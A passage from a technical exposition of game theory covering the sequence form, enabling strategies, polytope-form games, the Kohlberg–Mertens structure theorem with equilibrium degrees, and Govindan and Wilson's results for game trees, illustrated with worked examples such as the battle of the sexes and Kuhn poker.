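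Here the empty sequence's probability of 1 carries over in full to both information sets, so the four probabilities after it add up to 2. Player 1's opening determines which of the two choices player 2 will face, so player 2 needs a complete set of probabilities for each. Carminati and colleagues similarly note that one player's numbers need not form a probability distribution over the endings, although the products of all players' numbers and the chance probabilities do.

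Every strategy gives a realization plan, whose entries are the factors from the proof of Kuhn's theorem. For a behaviour strategy, the entry for a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its actions, and for a mixed strategy it is the total weight of the pure strategies that choose all of those actions. A pure strategy gives each sequence a 0 or a 1 and satisfies the equations. Since the equations are linear, mixtures of pure strategies satisfy them too.

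Conversely, every solution of the three conditions comes from a strategy. If σ is the sequence leading to an information set and σa continues it with action a, the behaviour strategy plays a with probability

x(σa) / x(σ).

This is the conversion formula from Kuhn's theorem, written with sequence probabilities. The three conditions therefore describe exactly what a player can do.

When x(σ) is zero, the division is undefined and any probabilities are valid. Cao and Dang point out that one realization plan can therefore correspond to infinitely many behaviour strategies. They add that the sequence form loses its computational advantage when one needs a player's expected payoff conditional on reaching a particular information set. Like the reduced normal form, the sequence form alone cannot settle questions about subgame perfection.

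### Payoffs and sizes

Each ending lies at the end of one sequence for each player, and the probability of that sequence is the player's factor in the ending's probability. A player's expected payoff is the sum, over all endings, of the ending's probability times the payoff there. In the running example, player 1 expects

7x(L)y(l₁) + 0x(L)y(r₁) + 10x(RL₁)y(l) + 2x(RR₁)y(l) + 1x(RL₁)y(r) + 8x(RR₁)y(r).

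If player 1 plays L with probability 0.4, RL₁ with 0.45 and RR₁ with 0.15, and player 2 answers L with l₁ and tosses a fair coin after R, the sum is 6.025. Each term multiplies one of player 1's numbers by one of player 2's, so the sum is linear in each player's plan when the other's is fixed. The same holds for three or more players, where each term has more factors.

With two players, the payoffs can be stored in a table with a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. Each cell contains the payoff at the matching ending multiplied by the probability of the chance moves. If several endings share a pair of sequences, the cell contains the sum of these products, and if no ending matches the pair, the cell is empty. In the running example, only six of the 25 cells correspond to endings.

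The saving is much larger in von Stengel's tree with 20 opening moves, where player 1 has 41 sequences but 1,048,576 pure strategies. The pure strategies remain as the corners of the set of realization plans, which is a polytope, a bounded region cut out by finitely many linear inequalities. In this tree the polytope is a 20-dimensional cube, with 2²⁰ corners but only 40 faces of the highest dimension, one for each condition that a probability is not negative. The sequence form describes the cube by these faces instead of writing each point as a weighted average of corners, as a mixed strategy does.

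One could also keep the corners and use only a few at a time. Any point in a polytope of dimension d is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners, so 21 pure strategies are enough to reproduce any strategy in this tree. But different strategies need different corners, so no single short list of variables covers them all. In 1972 Robert Wilson used a related idea in a method for two-player games, which stores only the pure strategies currently in use.

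Von Stengel and colleagues compared the sequence form with the reduced normal form in computational experiments and found that only the sequence form remained tractable for larger games.

### Why the player must remember

The equation for an information set needs a single number on its right-hand side, the probability of the sequence that leads there. Without perfect recall, several sequences may lead to the same information set.

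Suppose a player sees the result of a coin toss and chooses a or b after heads, or c or d after tails. The player then forgets both the coin and the choice, and picks e or f. Four sequences lead to this last information set. Writing a separate equation for each, such as x(ae) + x(af) = x(a), would allow a plan to play a and e after heads, and c and f after tails, which requires remembering the coin or the choice. No mixed strategy can do this, since every pure strategy names a single action for the last information set.

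The earlier example, in which a player goes left or right and then forgets which, leads to a different difficulty. Separate equations for the two sequences describe that player's mixed strategies correctly, because each combination of two moves is itself a pure strategy. To describe behaviour strategies, one must also require the same probability of going left at both nodes, which means that

x(left, left) × x(right) = x(right, left) × x(left).

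This condition multiplies two of the player's own variables, which is what the sequence form was meant to avoid.

Carminati and colleagues represent a player's strategy as a vector, which works even for players with imperfect recall. The vector has one entry for each ending of the game. For a pure strategy, an entry is 1 if the strategy makes all the player's choices on the path to that ending, and 0 otherwise. A mixed strategy's vector is a weighted average of these. With imperfect recall, there is probably no general way to quickly write a short list of linear constraints that describes the resulting polytope. Such a list would give a fast way to determine whether a player can guarantee a given payoff, a problem that Koller and Megiddo (1992) proved is NP-hard with imperfect recall. A fast general method for it would therefore also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method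 is known.

### Who discovered the sequence form

At least two researchers found the sequence form independently. Romanovsky (also spelled Romanovskii) showed in a three-page note, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game* (1962), how to turn a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall into a matrix game whose strategies satisfy linear constraints. English-speaking game theorists overlooked the note for about three decades. In 1988 Reinhard Selten also used sequences to make payoffs linear, but not for computation.

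Koller and Megiddo wrote down the linear constraints in 1992 as part of a method that solves zero-sum games with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree. They used sequences for one player but kept pure strategies for the other, so the number of inequalities could be exponential, and their method generated them only as needed. The version in general use today comes from *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (von Stengel, 1996). It uses sequences for every player and reduces the size of the description from exponential to linear. Carminati and colleagues credit Romanovsky with the discovery and von Stengel with rediscovering it.

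Govindan and Wilson introduced enabling strategies in 2002 to study how equilibria vary with the payoffs at the endings of a fixed tree. For this they needed a strategy set without redundant dimensions. Pahl describes their construction as essentially equivalent to the sequence form.

### Keeping only the last actions

The payoff formula for the running example contains x(L), x(RL₁) and x(RR₁), but not x(∅) or x(R). Player 1's full list of moves in a play is never ∅ or R, because player 1 always moves at the start and always moves again after R. An enabling strategy omits such entries and keeps only the probabilities of sequences that end at terminal nodes. It is the projection of a realization plan onto those sequences.

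In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection in Generic Extensive-Form Games*, Govindan and Wilson (2025) define the same vector directly from mixed strategies. They call an action a player's last action if, on some path to an ending, the player does not move again after it. For each last action, they add up the weights of all pure strategies that choose it and all the player's earlier actions leading to it. If a player has no move on the path to an ending, their factor in that ending's probability is 1. They point out that the resulting enabling strategies have as few dimensions as behaviour strategies while keeping the linear payoffs of mixed strategies.

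Player 1's last actions in the running example are L, L₁ and R₁. With the probabilities used above, the enabling strategy is (0.4, 0.45, 0.15). The entry for L₁ is the probability that player 1 plays R and then L₁, which is the probability of R times the probability of L₁ after R, or 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

Leaving out R loses no information, since its probability is the sum of the entries for L₁ and R₁. The same is true in any tree with perfect recall. If a sequence never ends at a terminal node, the player must move again after it, and the probabilities of its continuations at any one of the next information sets add up to its own probability. One can therefore recover the missing entries by working backwards from the last actions.

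Player 1's three entries are non-negative and add up to 1, so player 1's enabling strategies form a triangle with corners at L, RL₁ and RR₁. Player 2 has entries for the last actions l₁, r₁, l and r. The first two add up to 1 and so do the last two, so player 2's enabling strategies form a parallelogram, which is a flattened version of the tetrahedron of mixed strategies. Pahl notes that the joint dimension of the two players' strategy sets falls from 6 to 4. The reduced normal form only lowers it to 5, because it merges only player 1's duplicate strategies.

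In Kuhn poker, each player has six information sets with two actions each, which gives 12 actions and, counting the empty sequence, 13 sequences.

| Kuhn poker | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure strategies | 64 | 64 |
| Pure strategies after merging duplicates | 27 | 64 |
| Sequences | 13 | 13 |
| Last actions | 12 | 12 |
| Dimension of the set of realization plans | 6 | 6 |

Player 1 has three ways to play each card, which form the corners of a triangle. The triangles for the three cards combine into a six-dimensional polytope with 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 corners. Player 2 has two independent choices for each card, which give a square, and the three squares combine into a six-dimensional cube with 64 corners. Describing a strategy takes six independent numbers for either player, although they have different numbers of reduced plans. The table of payoffs by sequence has 169 cells, 30 of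 which correspond to endings, while the full normal form has 4,096 cells.

Enabling strategies save only one entry per player here. "Check" counts as one of player 1's last actions because the game ends if player 2 also checks, even though player 1 sometimes moves again after it. The main advantage of enabling strategies over realization plans is therefore usually that their entries match the terms in which a player's payoff is linear, rather than that they are shorter. This match is convenient for proofs about how equilibria change with payoffs.

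### Games on polytopes

The sets of mixed strategies, realization plans and enabling strategies are all polytopes, so Pahl treats games written with any of them as polytope-form games. In such a game, each player chooses a point in a polytope, and each player's payoff is affine (linear plus a constant) in each player's choice when the other choices are held fixed. A normal-form game is the special case in which each polytope is a simplex, such as a triangle or tetrahedron, whose points represent the probability distributions over a finite list of strategies. Jean-François Mertens studied polytope-form games in 2004 under the name "strategic-form games", which Pahl changed because the term has other uses.

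A reduction map shrinks a player's polytope by merging strategies that have the same effect. The map must be affine, so that it sends mixtures to the corresponding mixtures, and it must reach every point of the new polytope. It may merge two strategies only if they give every player the same payoff, whatever the other players do. This last condition covers all players' payoffs because two strategies that are equally good for the player who uses them may affect an opponent differently.

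One can then define the payoff at a point of the new polytope as the payoff of any strategy that the map sends there. Nash equilibria carry over in both directions because the map sends each profitable deviation in the larger game to an equally profitable one in the smaller game, and each profitable deviation in the smaller game is the image of at least one such deviation.

Deleting redundant pure strategies from the normal form is a reduction in this sense, even if "redundant" includes strategies equivalent to mixtures of others. The reduction maps each deleted strategy to an equivalent mixture of the remaining ones. The map from mixed to enabling strategies is also a reduction. Unlike deletion, it can merge two mixtures without removing any pure strategy, as it does for player 2 in the running example.

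Merging all strategies that have the same effect on payoffs gives what Pahl calls the reduced polytope form. Pahl proves that if two polytope-form games have a common reduction, their reduced polytope forms have the same strategy sets up to an affine change of coordinates.

### Redundancy that depends on the payoffs

Using enabling strategies merges only those strategies that are realization-equivalent, but particular payoffs may allow further merging. Pahl shows that there is always an affine map from the enabling strategies onto the reduced polytope form, and that the reduced form can have a lower dimension.

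We can keep the tree of the running example and change its payoffs. Every ending after L now gives both players 0. After R, player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their moves match (l with L₁ or r with R₁) and loses 1 otherwise. Player 2's choice between l₁ and r₁ no longer affects either player's payoff, so the parallelogram shrinks to a line segment that represents only the probability of l. Opening with L now has the same effect as opening with R and then choosing L₁ or R₁ with equal probability, since both give each player an expected payoff of 0 whatever player 2 does. Player 1's triangle therefore also shrinks to a segment, with L at its midpoint. The joint dimension falls from 4 to 2, leaving a simple matching game.

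A small change in payoffs can undo this extra reduction. If the payoff to player 1 after L and l₁ rises from 0 to 0.01, player 2's choice between l₁ and r₁ matters again and L no longer has the same effect as the coin toss, so both segments expand to their original shapes. Enabling strategies keep the same shape whatever the payoffs, so they are better suited to comparing nearby games.

They are also easier to construct. For two-player games, one can start from the sequence form and find which strategies have the same effect by solving a system of linear equations about as large as the sequence form's payoff tables. Pahl warns that computing the reduced polytope form may be intractable because it involves writing out the normal form first, but this seems too pessimistic for two-player games. The remaining difficulty is that the polytope obtained by merging equivalent strategies may need many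 more inequalities than the original one.

Even the enabling form allows more payoff functions than the tree can produce. In the running example, a payoff function that is affine in each player's strategy takes 3 × 3 = 9 numbers to specify, because each player's set contributes two dimensions and a constant. The full normal form takes 16 per player, but the tree has only six endings. The three surplus numbers let payoffs depend on a move player 2 never gets to make. For example, one would let player 1's payoff from opening with L depend on how player 2 would have answered R. Pahl shows that the payoff functions that come from the tree always form a linear subspace, with one dimension for each player at each ending.

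## What does the structure theorem say for games in normal form?

If we fix the players and pure strategies of a normal-form game and let the payoffs take any values, the equilibrium graph is the set of all pairs of a game and one of its Nash equilibria. A two-by-two game has eight payoffs, so the two-by-two games form an eight-dimensional space. The graph has one point above each game for every equilibrium of that game.

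Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, wanted to know which equilibria are self-enforcing. One of their tools was a theorem about the shape of the equilibrium graph, which game theorists now call the structure theorem. It has two parts:

- The equilibrium graph is homeomorphic to the space of payoffs. This means that there is a continuous one-to-one map from the graph onto the payoff space, and its inverse is also continuous.
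- Following this inverse with the projection that drops the equilibrium and keeps the game gives a map from the payoff space to itself. One can continuously deform this map into the identity, which leaves every point where it is.

The first part rules out holes, branches and separate pieces. The graph can still fold over itself, which is why a game can have several equilibria. The second part limits the folding enough to show that almost every game has an odd number of equilibria.

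### One player and two actions

Suppose a single player chooses between actions a and b. Let d be the payoff from a minus the payoff from b, and let x be the probability of choosing a. The only optimal choice is x = 0 when d is negative and x = 1 when d is positive. When d is zero, any x from 0 to 1 is optimal. Plotted against d, the optimal choices form a bent line that runs along x = 0 until d = 0, rises vertically to x = 1, and continues along x = 1.

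Adding the two coordinates to get t = d + x straightens this line. The bottom piece covers the values of t below 0, the vertical piece covers those from 0 to 1, and the top piece covers those above 1. Every number t comes from exactly one point on the bent line. At that point, x is the number from 0 to 1 closest to t, and d is t − x. For example, t = 0.3 gives x = 0.3 and d = 0, while t = 2.5 gives x = 1 and d = 1.5.

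The map from t back to the payoff difference is d = t − x, which rises, stays flat for t between 0 and 1, and then rises again. Replacing x with (1 − s)x and increasing s from 0 to 1 deforms this map into the identity. The result always stays within 1 of t.

### The general construction

With several players, the payoff from a pure strategy depends on what the others do. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore split each player's payoffs into a fixed part and a bonus for each pure strategy, which the player receives for using that strategy whatever the others do. The bonus is the strategy's average payoff over all combinations of the other players' pure strategies, and the fixed part is what remains. The homeomorphism changes only the bonuses.

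Govindan, Laraki and Pahl (2020), in *On Sustainable Equilibria*, use the following version of the battle of the sexes, a game in which both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| t | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Player 1's bonuses are 1.5 for t and 1 for b. The fixed part of player 1's payoff is then 1.5 at (t, l), −1.5 at (t, r), −1 at (b, l) and 1 at (b, r). The game has two pure equilibria, (t, l) and (b, r), and a mixed one in which player 1 plays t with probability 0.6 and player 2 plays l with probability 0.4.

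For each player in an equilibrium, let z be the vector whose entry for each pure strategy is the probability that the player plays it plus its expected payoff against the other players' equilibrium strategies. In the mixed equilibrium, t and b each give player 1 an expected payoff of 1.2, so player 1's z is (0.6 + 1.2, 0.4 + 1.2) = (1.8, 1.6). The homeomorphism replaces player 1's bonuses, (1.5, 1), with z and changes player 2's bonuses in the same way.

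To reverse the map, we first recover each player's strategy from z. It is the point nearest to z in the player's simplex of mixed strategies. Adsul, Garg and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Algorithms for Rank-1 Bimatrix Games*, describe the entries of z as the heights of poles standing in water. We adjust the water level until the lengths above the surface add up to 1, and these lengths are the strategy's probabilities. For z = (1.8, 1.6), the level is 1.2, which gives probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. In the equilibrium (t, l), player 1's z is (4, 0), so the level is 3 and t has probability 1.

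We then subtract the strategy from z to get the expected payoffs, which are (1.2, 1.2) in the mixed equilibrium. Against player 2's strategy, the fixed part contributes (−0.3, 0.2) to these payoffs, and subtracting that contribution gives the original bonuses, (1.5, 1). The procedure works for any fixed part and any vectors z, and each step is continuous. Every point of the payoff space therefore gives one game and one combination of strategies. We still need to check that these strategies are an equilibrium of that game.

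### Why the nearest point is a best reply

A point x of the simplex is the nearest one to z exactly when every other point y of the simplex satisfies

(y − x) · (z − x) ≤ 0.

Geometrically, the direction from x to z must make an angle of at least 90 degrees with the direction from x to y. If the angle were smaller, moving slightly from x towards y would bring us closer to z.

In the construction, z − x is the vector p of expected payoffs, so the condition becomes y · p ≤ x · p. The left side is the player's expected payoff from strategy y, and the right side is the expected payoff from x. The nearest-point condition is therefore the best-reply condition, and if it holds for every player, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In the water picture, every pure strategy in use earns a payoff equal to the water level, and no other pure strategy earns more.

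### A sign for each equilibrium

Let f be the map from the payoff space to itself in the second part of the theorem. The points that f sends to a particular game correspond one-to-one to that game's equilibria. f is differentiable at most points. If its derivative matrix has a nonzero determinant at the point corresponding to an equilibrium, f is invertible nearby, so the equilibrium is isolated and moves smoothly as the payoffs change. The equilibrium has degree +1 if the determinant is positive, which means f preserves orientation near that point, and −1 if it is negative, which means f reverses orientation.

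In the battle of the sexes, we can find the signs by looking only at differences. Let u be the entry for t minus the entry for b in player 1's z, and let v be the entry for l minus the entry for r in player 2's. Let X be the probability of t minus that of b, and Y the probability of l minus that of r. By the nearest-point rule, X is u cut off at −1 and 1, and Y is v cut off in the same way. With the fixed part of this game, f sends (u, v) to

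(u − X − 2.5Y, v − Y − 2.5X).

These two numbers are the differences between each player's bonuses. In the original game they are 0.5 and −0.5, and exactly three points (u, v) lead there:

| Equilibrium | (u, v) | f near this point | Determinant | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (t, l) | (4, 3) | (u − 3.5, v − 3.5) | 1 | +1 |
| Mixed | (0.2, −0.2) | (−2.5v, −2.5u) | −6.25 | −1 |
| (b, r) | (−3, −4) | (u + 3.5, v + 3.5) | 1 | +1 |

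Near the two pure equilibria, f only shifts points. Near the mixed one, it swaps the two coordinates, which reverses orientation. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off. Any strict equilibrium has degree +1 because a small change in z leaves the nearest point at the same corner of the simplex, so f again only shifts points.

*Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) restates Lloyd Shapley's 1974 shortcut for finding the degree of an equilibrium in a two-player game. It applies to nondegenerate games, in which no strategy that mixes k pure strategies has more than k pure best replies. If all payoffs are positive and each player mixes k pure strategies, the degree is (−1)ᵏ⁺¹ times the sign of det A × det B, where A and B are the players' payoff tables restricted to the strategies in use.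 Adding 1 to every payoff in the battle of the sexes makes them all positive without changing the equilibria. For the mixed equilibrium, both determinants are then 11 and k is 2, so the degree is −1.

Mixed equilibria can also have degree +1. Govindan and colleagues consider a game in which two players each pick one of three options, and both get 10 if their picks match and 0 otherwise. The three pure equilibria have degree +1, the three that mix two options have degree −1, and the one that mixes all three has degree +1. These seven degrees also sum to +1.

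Many authors call this number the "index" and define it using a map whose fixed points are the equilibria. One such map adds each player's expected payoffs to their strategy and then takes the nearest point of the simplex. Govindan and colleagues explain that the index and the degree agree.

### Why the signs sum to +1

The deformation in the second part of the theorem is

fₛ(z) = sz + (1 − s)f(z),

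where s runs from 0 to 1. At s = 0 this is f, and the solutions of fₛ(z) = G correspond to the equilibria of the game G. At s = 1 it is the identity, which has the single solution z = G, with determinant 1.

Between s = 0 and s = 1, solutions may move, merge or disappear. They stay in a bounded region, because z and f(z) differ only by the strategies and the fixed part's expected payoffs, which are bounded. In the battle of the sexes, for example, each coordinate of (u, v) differs from the matching coordinate of f by at most 3.5. By a standard property of continuous maps, solutions that stay in a bounded region can appear or disappear only in groups whose signs cancel. The signs therefore sum to +1 at both s = 0 and s = 1.

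If every equilibrium has degree +1 or −1 and the degrees sum to +1, then for some r, there are r equilibria with degree +1 and r − 1 with degree −1. The total is 2r − 1, which is odd. This holds for generic games. Govindan and colleagues note that the exceptions form a closed set of lower dimension in the payoff space, so payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution are almost never in it.

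John Harsanyi proved the odd-number result in 1973, before the structure theorem. For nondegenerate two-player games, the Lemke–Howson algorithm of 1964 gives another proof. Its paths connect equilibria in pairs, except for one path that starts at an artificial point where both players' vectors are zero. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (von Stengel, 2021) shows that the two ends of each path have opposite signs. The artificial point has sign −1, so the signs of the real equilibria sum to +1.

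Changing the payoffs can make equilibria with opposite degrees cancel. Suppose we add k to both of player 1's payoffs in row t of the battle of the sexes. In the mixed equilibrium, player 2's probability of l falls to (2 − k)/5, while player 1 still plays t with probability 0.6. When k reaches 2, a line of equilibria connects the mixed equilibrium to (b, r): player 2 plays r, and player 1 plays t with any probability from 0 to 0.6. When k is above 2, t is always better than b, so only (t, l) remains. The mixed equilibrium, with degree −1, and (b, r), with degree +1, have disappeared together. The game with k = 2 is not generic, but one can also assign a degree to a connected set of equilibria such as this line.

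### When the count is even

A game can have an even number of equilibria even if all of them are isolated. Pahl (2026), in *Index and Robustness of Mixed Equilibria*, discusses an example by E. Solan and O. N. Solan in which three players each choose a or b. Let e₁, e₂ and e₃ be the amounts by which their probabilities of choosing a exceed one half. All three players are indifferent when

e₂ − e₃ + e₂e₃ = 0, e₃ − e₁ + e₃e₁ = 0, e₁ − e₂ + e₁e₂ = 0.

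If one of these numbers is zero, all of them are. If none is zero, dividing each equation by its product term and adding the results gives 3 = 0, which is impossible. So the only equilibrium in which everyone mixes has all probabilities equal to one half. Checking the cases where some player does not mix gives only one more equilibrium, in which everyone plays a.

The second equilibrium is strict, so it has degree +1. The determinant is zero at the mixed equilibrium, so the sign rule doesn't apply there. Its degree is the sum of the signs of the nearby equilibria after a small generic change in payoffs. Since the degrees of the two equilibria must add up to +1, the mixed one has degree 0. Pahl proves that an isolated equilibrium in which all three players mix all their strategies can have any integer as its degree. With two players, such an equilibrium can only have degree +1 or −1.

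### What a positive sign means

Since the signs sum to +1, every generic game has at least one equilibrium with degree +1. Govindan and colleagues prove that an isolated equilibrium has degree +1 exactly when one can make it the only equilibrium by adding strategies that are inferior replies to it. In the battle of the sexes, one new strategy for each player, c for player 1 and m for player 2, is enough to single out (t, l):

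| | l | r | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| b | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | −2, 4 |
| c | 1, 0 | 4, −2 | −1, −1 |

Player 1 always does better with c than with b, and player 2 always does better with m than with r. Once b and r are eliminated, t is always better than c and l is always better than m, so (t, l) is the only equilibrium. Adding inferior replies cannot make the mixed equilibrium unique in this way, because a unique equilibrium must have degree +1 and the mixed equilibrium's degree stays at −1.

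An equilibrium with degree +1 exists, but it may be hard to find. Finding any equilibrium of a two-player game is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that involve starting from one known endpoint in a huge network of directed paths and finding another. Kontogiannis and colleagues prove that finding an equilibrium with degree +1 in a nondegenerate two-player game is complete for PPADS, where the answer must be the end of a path rather than the start of another. PPADS contains PPAD, and nobody has shown that the two are equal, so requiring degree +1 may make the problem harder.

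### Other strategy sets and smaller families of games

The argument uses few special properties of the simplex. The nearest-point inequality holds for any closed convex set, and strategies stay bounded in any polytope. Pahl therefore extends both parts of the theorem to polytope-form games, with payoffs ranging over all functions that are affine in each player's strategy. The water-level rule no longer applies, but the nearest point may still be easy to find. In the running example, we can draw player 2's enabling strategies as a square whose coordinates are the probabilities of l₁ and l. To find the point of the square nearest to z, we replace any coordinate of z below 0 with 0 and any coordinate above 1 with 1.

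*A general structure theorem for the Nash equilibrium correspondence* (Predtetchinski, 2009) extends the result to strategy sets that are compact and convex (closed, bounded and without dents). Payoffs must be continuous, and each player's payoff must be concave and continuously differentiable in that player's own strategy, but payoffs need not be affine. Because of concavity, a strategy is a best reply whenever no small move away from it raises the payoff to first order. This gives the nearest-point inequality again, with the payoff's gradient in place of the vector of expected payoffs. Predtetchinski also proves that the equilibrium graph is not knotted, meaning that a continuous deformation of the space around it can flatten it into a plain copy of the space of games. A knotted loop cannot be turned into a circle by such a deformation, even though it is homeomorphic to one.

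The theorem may need a new proof if the payoffs are restricted to a smaller family. Kohlberg and Mertens's map can turn a zero-sum game into one that is not zero-sum, because it changes the two players' bonuses separately. For two-player games, Adsul and colleagues construct a different homeomorphism that leaves the sum of the two payoff tables unchanged. The equilibrium graph of zero-sum games of a given size is therefore homeomorphic to the space of those games.

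A game tree can also produce only some of the payoffs possible in normal form. These cannot include a bonus for planning a move that play never reaches. Govindan and Wilson showed that the structure theorem fails for some trees.

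## What did Govindan and Wilson prove for game trees?

Kohlberg and Mertens's theorem lets every entry of the payoff table vary independently, but a game tree usually has far fewer payoffs than its table. Von Stengel's tree with 20 opening moves has 40 endings, and so 80 payoffs for two players, while its full table has about 21 million cells and 42 million payoffs. The games this tree can produce form an 80-dimensional subspace of a space with about 42 million dimensions.

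The shape of the equilibrium graph over the whole space does not determine its shape over such a slice. For example, a saddle-shaped surface is smooth everywhere, but a horizontal plane through its centre cuts it in two lines that cross. Results about generic games don't help, because a whole slice can lie inside the set of exceptional games. This often happens with trees. Pahl notes that continua of mixed-strategy equilibria are particularly common in extensive-form games.

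In *Structure theorems for game trees*, Govindan and Wilson (2002) studied whether an analog of the theorem holds when only the payoffs at the endings vary. They found a counterexample for equilibrium outcomes, which are the probability distributions over endings that equilibria produce. They then proved a strong positive theorem for players who must give every path some probability, and a weaker one without that requirement.

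### One outcome or two

A tree with three endings is enough to show the failure. Player 1 chooses T, which ends the game, or B. After B, player 2 sees the move and chooses L or R. Let x be player 1's payoff after B and L, and fix the other payoffs as follows:

| Ending | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 2 |
| B, L | x | 1 |
| B, R | 0 | 0 |

If x = 0, player 1 gets 1 from T and 0 from B, whatever player 2 does. The only equilibrium outcome is T.

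If x = 2, there are two equilibrium outcomes. In one, player 1 plays B and player 2 answers with L. In the other, player 1 plays T because player 2 plans to answer B with R at least half the time. There are no others because if player 1 plays B with positive probability, player 2 must always answer with L, and player 1 then strictly prefers B.

All three outcomes, the one at x = 0 and the two at x = 2, survive any small change in the six payoffs. The outcome T at x = 2 depends on player 2's threat to play R after B. Player 2 never has to carry out this threat, so changing player 2's payoffs makes no difference, and after a small change in player 1's payoffs, T is still better for player 1 than B followed by R.

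If the graph of equilibrium outcomes were homeomorphic to the six-dimensional space of payoffs, then, as in the normal-form case, composing the inverse of the homeomorphism with the projection onto games would give a continuous map from the payoff space to itself. The points that this map sends to a game would correspond to the game's equilibrium outcomes. Because outcomes are probabilities, these points would stay bounded whenever the payoffs do, so their signed count would be the same for every game.

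At x = 0 and x = 2, every nearby game has exactly one outcome close to each outcome listed above, so each listed outcome would count as +1 or −1. The total would be odd at x = 0, which has one outcome, and even at x = 2, which has two. This contradiction rules out every homeomorphism between the graph and the payoff space, not only those with the deformation property from the second part of Kohlberg and Mertens's theorem.

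In the one-player example from the previous section, the optimal choices formed a bent line with a bottom, a vertical and a top part. Here, the graph of the probability of B against x also has these three parts. The top part starts at x = 1, where the vertical part connects it to the bottom part. But the bottom part continues to the right forever, because the threat of R makes T an equilibrium outcome for every x. Three branches therefore meet at the point where x = 1 and the probability of B is zero, so no continuous change of coordinates can turn the graph into a line.

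The junction depends on the payoff after B and R. If player 1 got 3 there instead of 0, the threat would no longer deter player 1, and T would be an equilibrium outcome only for x up to 1. The bottom part would then end where the vertical part begins, as in the one-player example.

### Outcomes and strategies

The counterexample concerns outcomes because a graph of strategies would fail for a simpler reason. When x = 2, T is a best response for player 1 as long as player 2 plans to play L with probability at most 1/2. The equilibria with outcome T therefore form a line segment in this game and in every nearby game. This part of the graph has seven dimensions, six for the payoffs and one for player 2's plan, so no homeomorphism can map it into a six-dimensional space.

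Using outcomes removes this surplus by treating the whole segment as a single point. Govindan and Wilson (2025), in *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection*, note that a tree with generic payoffs has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes. The graph of outcomes therefore has finitely many points above almost every game, as the normal-form graph does, which made it the natural place to look for a structure theorem. However, the three-ending tree shows that this finiteness is not enough for a structure theorem to hold.

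The normal form of the same tree has no such difficulty. For x = 2 it is

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| B | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The table has eight payoffs and the tree has six, because the two cells in row T stand for the same ending. Kohlberg and Mertens allow the payoffs in those cells to differ. If we add a small amount δ to player 2's payoff in the cell for T and L, player 2 always prefers L, so every equilibrium with outcome T disappears. If we instead add δ to player 2's payoff in the cell for T and R, that cell becomes a strict equilibrium with degree +1. There is also a nearby mixed equilibrium with degree −1, in which player 1 plays B with probability δ/(1 + δ) and player 2 plays L with probability 1/2.

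With either change, the degrees of the equilibria near T sum to 0. The equilibrium in which player 1 plays B and player 2 plays L is strict and adds +1, so the total is +1, as the theorem requires. Changing the payoffs at the endings cannot make the payoffs in the two cells of row T differ. When only those payoffs vary, the T outcome neither disappears nor splits, and the count fails.

### Giving every path some probability

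The outcome T depends on a plan that player 2 never has to carry out. Govindan and Wilson's theorem for perturbed strategies rules out such plans by requiring every path through the tree to have positive probability.

In Pahl's account of the theorem, the tree has perfect recall. An enabling strategy is a vector of probabilities for the sequences that end at terminal nodes, and each player chooses from a polytope in the relative interior of the set of these strategies. The relative interior of a flat shape is the shape without its edge. In the running example, player 1's enabling strategies form a triangle, and the permitted strategies could form a slightly smaller triangle inside it. Every entry of a permitted strategy is positive. The smaller polytope can be as close to the full set as we like.

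One way to choose the smaller polytope is to require a minimum probability, such as 0.1, for every action at every information set. If x(σ) is the probability of the sequence leading to an information set, this condition is x(σa) ≥ 0.1x(σ) for each action a. The condition is linear, so the permitted strategies still form a polytope.

A restricted equilibrium is a combination of permitted strategies from which no player can gain by switching to another permitted strategy. The theorem has the same two parts as the one for normal-form games:

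- The graph of restricted equilibria over the payoffs at the endings is homeomorphic to the space of those payoffs.
- Following the inverse with the projection onto games gives a map from the payoff space to itself that one can continuously deform into the identity.

The three-ending tree shows the effect when each action must have probability at least 0.1. Player 1 must now sometimes play B, so player 2 plays L as often as permitted, with probability 0.9. Player 1 then gets 1 from T and 0.9x from B. In the restricted equilibrium, player 1 therefore plays B with probability 0.1 when x is below 10/9 and 0.9 when x is above 10/9. At x = 10/9, every probability between the two is possible, so the equilibria again form a bent line, without the extra branch.

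At x = 2, the only restricted equilibrium has player 1 playing B and player 2 playing L, each with probability 0.9. It is close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, but isn't one because both players use an inferior action a tenth of the time. If we lifted the restriction for one player, player 1 could gain 0.08 by always playing B, or player 2 could gain 0.09 by always playing L.

### The map

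We cannot prove this theorem with Kohlberg and Mertens's map, because it can turn a game that comes from the tree into one that does not. At the equilibrium in the table above where player 1 plays B and player 2 plays L, the map changes player 2's bonuses for L and R. Each bonus applies to a whole column, including its cell in row T, so player 2's payoffs in that row change from 2 and 2 to 2.5 and 1. No assignment of payoffs to the tree's three endings gives this table.

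Govindan and Wilson therefore attach each bonus to an action in the tree. The player receives the bonus only if play ends with that action as the player's last one. For one player and an ending z, let i be the player's last action on the path to z. The map replaces the player's payoff at z with

H(z) = G(z) − g(i) + p(i) + v(i).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- G(z) is the player's original payoff at z.
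- g(i) is the bonus for i, which is the player's average payoff over all endings with i as the player's last action, with equal weight on each ending.
- p(i) is the entry for i in the player's enabling strategy.
- v(i) is the sum, over the same endings, of the player's payoff times the probability that chance and the other players make all their choices on the path to that ending.

If the player has no move on the path to z, then H(z) = G(z). The player's expected payoff is the sum of p(i)v(i) over all last actions, plus a term that does not depend on the player's own strategy. The vector v therefore serves the same purpose as the vector of expected payoffs in the normal-form construction.

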